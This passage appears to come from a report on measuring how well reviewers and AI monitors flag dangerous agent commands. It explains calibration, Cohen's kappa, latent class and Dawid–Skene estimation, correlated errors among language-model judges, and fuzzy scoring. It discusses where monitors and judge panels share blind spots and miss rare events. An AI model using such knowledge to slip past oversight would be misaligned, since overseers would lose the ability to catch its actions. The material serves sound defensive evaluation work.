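A calibration set of obviously harmless commands makes a reviewer look better than they are. False labels come mostly from harmless cases that resemble events, such as an authorised deletion, so the set needs many such cases. But including many of them overstates the reviewer's false-alarm rate on ordinary cases, unless the operator weights each kind of case by how common it is among the silent cases.

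Suppose the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 20% on the 2,000 silent cases nearest the threshold and 0.6% on the rest, which averages about 1%. An unweighted calibration set with equal numbers from both groups would give a rate of 10.3%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be about −11,500 misses. Weighting the calibration cases would give the correct average. Dobi and colleagues draw these cases from the daily sample itself and give them the same inverse-probability weights as in the main estimate.

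The extra hard cases improve precision only modestly here. With the best split, they make up about 10% of the calibration set instead of their natural 2%, which reduces the number of cases needed by a little over a quarter. The reduction would be larger if nearly all of the reviewer's false alarms came from a small group that the operator could identify in advance.

The operator also has to repeat the calibration, because error rates change. *Variation in Specificity of HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests over Place and Time* attributed about 90% of the disagreements between two rapid tests to false positives, whose rates differed between places and over time. Pinterest has people check a random part of each day's sample. It treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until it has relabelled the same posts and experts have checked the most influential ones. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate in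 the running example rose unnoticed from 1.0% to 1.1%, the corrected count would rise from 20 misses to 131 with no change in the monitor.

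## Several imperfect reviewers and no certain truth

The corrections so far need at least some cases whose true labels somebody knows. When nobody has any, an operator can still have several reviewers label the same cases and compare their verdicts. Suppose two reviewers label all 100,000 cases in the running example, each with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and make their errors independently:

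| | Events | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "event" | 81 | 10 | 91 |
| Only one says "event" | 18 | 1,978 | 1,996 |
| Neither says "event" | 1 | 97,912 | 97,913 |

They agree on 98.0% of the cases, nearly always because both call a harmless case harmless. But each reviewer flags only about 1.1% of cases, and two people who flagged that many at random would agree 97.85% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

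κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is only about 0.07 here, which reflects the base rate more than the reviewers. If half of the test cases were events, the same two people would agree on just 90% of cases, but kappa would be 0.80.

Agreement between reviewers is still informative about individual cases. A single reviewer's "event" verdict is right 8% of the time, but when a second reviewer concurs, it is right 89% of the time. The 89% figure depends heavily on the reviewers making their errors independently. If the second reviewer repeated one in ten of the first one's false alarms instead of one in a hundred, concurring verdicts would be right only 45% of the time.

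### Disagreement between equally good reviewers

Now suppose that the two reviewers see the same evidence in every case and differ only in their cut-offs. The stricter one has the same rates as before and a d′ of 3.6. The looser one has the same d′ but a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its hit rate is 97.5%. Although they are equally sensitive, they disagree on about 4,000 cases. This is twice as many as the independent pair, but kappa rises to 0.34.

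The direction of the disagreements helps distinguish the two situations. With different cut-offs, the looser reviewer says "event" and the stricter one says "harmless" in all 4,000 cases. In the independent pair, about 1,000 disagreements go each way.

In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-next rejected 96% of the correct recommendations that came with a detailed trace, and one of the Claude models rejected 30%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 66% of these recommendations. A difference in criterion could explain this, but because hit rates were near 100%, the Claude model may also have been better at recognising correct work.

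### Counting the unknowns

*Latent class models* treat the truth about each case as a hidden variable and estimate the base rate and every reviewer's error rates from the verdicts alone. The basic version assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether a case is an event, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help us predict another's.

Two reviewers and one stream of cases do not provide enough information, even with that assumption. Their verdicts fill four cells (both say "event", only the first does, only the second does, neither does). Since the total is known, that makes three independent counts. There are five unknowns, namely the base rate, two hit rates and two false-alarm rates. Assuming that the reviewers are equally good removes two unknowns and leaves three, but the two cells in which they disagree then have the same expected count, so there are only two useful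 counts. All of the following fit the first table's totals exactly:

| False-alarm rate of both | Hit rate of both | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.95% | 58% | 244 |
| 0.5% | 14.5% | 4,200 |
| 0 | 8.4% | 13,000 |

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) starts from this ambiguity. It looks for every evaluation of a group of judges that is logically consistent with their votes, including evaluations in which the judges' errors are correlated. Narrowing these to one requires more data or more assumptions.

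Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that a second population can supply the missing information. If the reviewers' error rates are the same in both streams, the second stream adds three counts and only one unknown, its base rate. In general, *R* reviewers and *S* streams give *S*(2ᴿ − 1) counts for 2*R* + *S* unknowns:

| | Independent counts | Unknowns |
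|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one stream | 3 | 5 |
| Two reviewers, two streams | 6 | 6 |
| Three reviewers, one stream | 7 | 7 |

The two streams must have different base rates, or the second adds no information. The equations also have another solution in which events and harmless cases are swapped, so the analyst has to assume that a reviewer does better than chance.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The estimated base rates were 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test had an estimated miss rate of 3.4% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and the Tine test 3.1% and 1.6%. The estimated miss rates were close to those observed among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, which were 3.0% for the Mantoux and 3.3% for the Tine. This agreement is reassuring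 because the method assumes that the tests are conditionally independent, and two skin tests may not be. Hui and Walter call the assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

The escalated and silent cases are probably unsuitable as the two streams, even though their base rates of 7.4% and 0.02% are far apart. The reviewers' error rates would have to be the same in both, and they probably differ because the harmless cases a monitor escalates tend to look worse than other harmless cases, and the events it misses tend to be harder to recognise than those it catches.

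### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With three or more reviewers, the usual way to find the estimates is an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Suppose reviewers A, B and C label 200 commands from a test set with many events. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each command as a provisional truth. This gives 100 events.
2. Compare each reviewer with the provisional truth. A has a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. B and C both have rates of 79% and 21%.
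3. Use the base rate and these error rates to calculate the probability that each command is an event. If only A flagged it, the odds are 1 × (0.87/0.13) × (0.21/0.79)² = 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.
4. Re-estimate the base rate and the error rates, counting each command as a fraction of an event. A command with a probability of 32% counts as 0.32 of an event and 0.68 of a harmless case. A's hit rate becomes 85%, and B's and C's become 74%.
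5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

After a few dozen rounds, A settles at a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and B and C settle at 70% and 30%:

| Who said "event" | Commands | Majority verdict | Probability of an event, first round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 45 | Event | 99% | 98% |
| A and one other | 42 | Event | 87% | 90% |
| B and C | 13 | Event | 68% | 38% |
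| A only | 13 | Harmless | 32% | 62% |
| B only or C only | 42 | Harmless | 13% | 10% |
| Nobody | 45 | Harmless | 1% | 2% |

The algorithm reversed the majority in 26 cases. B and C each agree with A more often than with each other, and if the reviewers' errors are conditionally independent, the best explanation is that A is more accurate. If A and B instead agreed often because they made the same mistakes, the algorithm would give both too much weight.

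### Shared blind spots

Suppose an operator adds a language model and a human reviewer to the monitor in the running example and has all three label every case. The language model catches the same 80 events as the monitor and misses the same 20. The human catches 90% of each group, and each of the three independently flags 1% of non-events. A latent class model that assumes conditional independence will estimate that there are about 80 events and that the monitor and the language model catch practically all of them. It will count the 18 missed events that only the human flagged as human false alarms, because they have the same labels as the 979 actual false alarms that only the human raised.

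With three reviewers and one stream, the number of unknowns equals the number of counts, so the model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. A fourth reviewer gives six more counts than unknowns, so the fit can be checked, but the checks are poor at finding the cause of a misfit. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted the independence model to 504,000 datasets. It typically overstated the hit rates of the correlated tests, with a median error of 9 percentage points. The usual plot for finding dependent pairs showed some misfit in 74% of cases, but it flagged the right pair only 12% of the time and the other two tests 65% of the time.

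Some models allow for dependence, but each dependence term adds another unknown. Even the simpler model that assumes independence may be better than trusting one reviewer completely. In another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence did much less damage than treating an imperfect test as the truth.

Planted events allow a more direct test of whether two reviewers' misses are independent. If they are, the second reviewer should catch the same share of events whether or not the first caught them. This was not the case for Anthropic's classifier and its paid testers, who tended to miss the same commands.

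Language models often share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. To summarise the dependence among *k* judges, they used the *effective sample size*

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models had a ρ of 0.21, so their average vote was only as precise as that of about 3.5 independent judges.

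GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using models from different companies did not help much, since the error correlation between frontier models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective sample size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

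Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, but on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, who were often divided, so some of the shared errors may be defensible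 answers.

Shared errors are especially misleading when one model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer.

When events are rare, the correlation between two reviewers' errors has to be measured among events alone, because a single correlation across all cases can hide the dependence that matters most, their shared misses. In the running example, a reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% makes 10 misses and 999 false alarms. If two such reviewers missed exactly the same 10 events but had independent false alarms, their error correlation across all cases would be only 0.01. Their errors would look almost independent, even though the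 second reviewer would find none of the events that the first had missed.

### When the model finds the wrong group

A latent class model divides cases into two groups that explain the pattern of verdicts, but neither group is guaranteed to correspond to the events. When events are rare, the model can instead pick out a larger group of harmless cases that confuse reviewers.

Suppose 999 of the harmless commands in the running example resemble dangerous ones, and each of three reviewers independently flags half of them. Each reviewer also flags about 0.5% of the other harmless commands, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 1%, and catches 90% of the 100 events. All three reviewers flag about 125 of the look-alikes but only 73 of the events. A two-group model fits these verdicts exactly with 922 "events", a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Most of these estimated events are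 look-alikes, but checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

Adding a third group to the model could separate the events from the look-alikes, but estimating it would take more reviewers, and someone would still have to inspect the cases to identify the groups. A random sample of 3,000 silent cases would not help with any of this, because it contains fewer than one event on average. The simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues are also a poor guide to streams where events are this rare, since at least 20% of their simulated patients had the disease.

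### Who settles the label

Operators who need one label per case can take a majority vote, have an expert label everything or send the expert only the cases on which ordinary reviewers disagree. Suppose the expert has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the ordinary reviewers have rates of 90% and 1%:

| Method | Events found if all errors are independent | Events found if the ordinary reviewers miss the same 10 | Harmless cases labelled as events | Cases the expert reads |
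|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | 97 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Two reviewers, with an expert for disagreements | 98 | 90 | 12 | about 2,000 |
| Expert alone | 95 | 95 | 100 | 100,000 |

When the reviewers' errors are independent, sending the expert only the cases they disagree on gives the best labels for a fiftieth of the expert's work. When the reviewers miss the same events, the expert never sees the 10 events that both passed. The expert also never sees harmless cases that both flagged. Sending the expert a random sample of the agreed cases would in principle reveal these errors, but finding 10 events among the nearly 98,000 cases that both reviewers passed is as hard as any other audit for rare misses.

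Having the expert read everything avoids the shared blind spot but not the expert's own errors. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a senior clinician as always right, which is tempting at least when the comparison is with junior students, biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Here, an operator who took the expert's labels as the truth would count 195 events, 100 of them harmless, and a flawless reviewer would appear to miss more than half of the 195.

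### Events by degree

All these methods assume that each case is either an event or harmless. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, drop that assumption. Their main example is air traffic control, where US rules defined a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A separation of 6 miles is not a conflict under the rule, but controllers may reasonably act on it. In the fuzzy version, that separation is a conflict to a degree of 0.87.

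Let *s* be the degree to which a case is an event and *r* the strength of the response, both between 0 and 1. The method divides each case among the four outcomes. The smaller of *s* and *r* counts as a hit, and the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r* counts as a correct rejection. If *r* is less than *s*, the difference, *s* − *r*, counts as a miss, and if *r* is greater, *r* − *s* counts as a false alarm.

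If a command is an event to a degree *s* of 0.8 and the monitor responds with a strength of 0.9, the case counts as 0.8 of a hit, 0.1 of a false alarm, 0.1 of a correct rejection and 0 of a miss. The four parts always add up to 1. Across all cases, the hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of *s*, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of 1 − *s*. The usual formulas then give d′ and *c* from these rates. For 19 illustrative cases, Parasuraman and colleagues get a hit rate of 77%, a false-alarm rate of 24% and a d′ of 1.47.

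The method keeps information that a yes-or-no label discards, but somebody has to choose the scale for *s*. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can look arbitrary, but reply that a sharp cut-off is often arbitrary too. The scale matters a great deal when events are rare. If the operator in the running example gave every harmless command an *s* of 0.01, those commands would add the equivalent of 999 events to the total, and the monitor's hit rate would fall from 80% to 8%.

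The decision to escalate is also usually yes or no. If a command is an event to a degree of 0.6, escalating it counts as 0.4 of a false alarm and letting it through counts as 0.6 of a miss, so even the better choice is partly wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that this makes it unfair to compare a yes-or-no detector with one that can give graded responses.

It is also doubtful whether d′ keeps its meaning under fuzzy scoring. Szalma and Hancock (2013), in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, had six students rate how long a square stayed on a screen, from 1 to 7. They conclude that the standard formulas are justified and that fuzzy scoring gives higher sensitivity when categories are ambiguous. One participant's d′ on the harder version rose from about 0.4 to 1.1. However, neither the equal-width nor the unequal-width model fitted another participant's fuzzy scores on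 the easier version.

A higher d′ isn't necessarily a better measurement either. The seven durations were equally common, so a participant who pressed the middle key every time would have a fuzzy hit rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 29%. The formulas would give this participant a d′ of 1.13 even if they couldn't tell the durations apart, whereas ordinary scoring would give zero. The formulas also count errors against a reviewer who ranks every case correctly but avoids the ends of the scale. Fuzzy degrees may be useful for recording how serious a case is, but a fuzzy d′ shouldn't be compared with an ordinary one.

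### Careless mistakes and different standards

Two reviewers may disagree because one of them misread a command, or because they have different views of what deserves escalation. Collecting more labels helps with misreadings, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it does not settle a difference in standards. If 60% of qualified reviewers would escalate a command and 40% would not, a thousand votes will measure that split precisely without showing which side is right.

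Having the same people label the same cases again, after enough time to forget them, helps to separate random slips from consistent differences between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each repeat their own verdict on 95% of a set of borderline commands but agree with each other on only 70%. If slips occur at random, eliminating them would reduce the disagreement only from 30% to about 28%.

The remaining disagreement may have different causes. If one reviewer consistently escalates more than the other, they may weigh misses and false alarms differently, and agreeing on how much each error matters could resolve the disagreement. If each consistently escalates commands that the other passes, they may be defining an event differently. For example, one may be asking whether the user authorised the command and the other whether it could do damage. In that case they need to agree on a definition,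 because averaging their votes would hide the conflict.

Kohli cites research showing that when people disagree about how sentences are related, the disagreement is systematic and not just noise. Disagreement about many escalation decisions, such as whether a user authorised an action, is probably systematic too.

When reviewers can't agree on the definition of an event, the operator can calculate the results under each definition. Suppose that 20 of the 100 events in the running example are disputed and that the monitor escalates 10 of those 20. Its hit rate is 80% if all 20 count as events and 70/80, or 87.5%, if none do. This range comes from the choice of definition, so collecting more votes on the same 20 commands would not narrow it.
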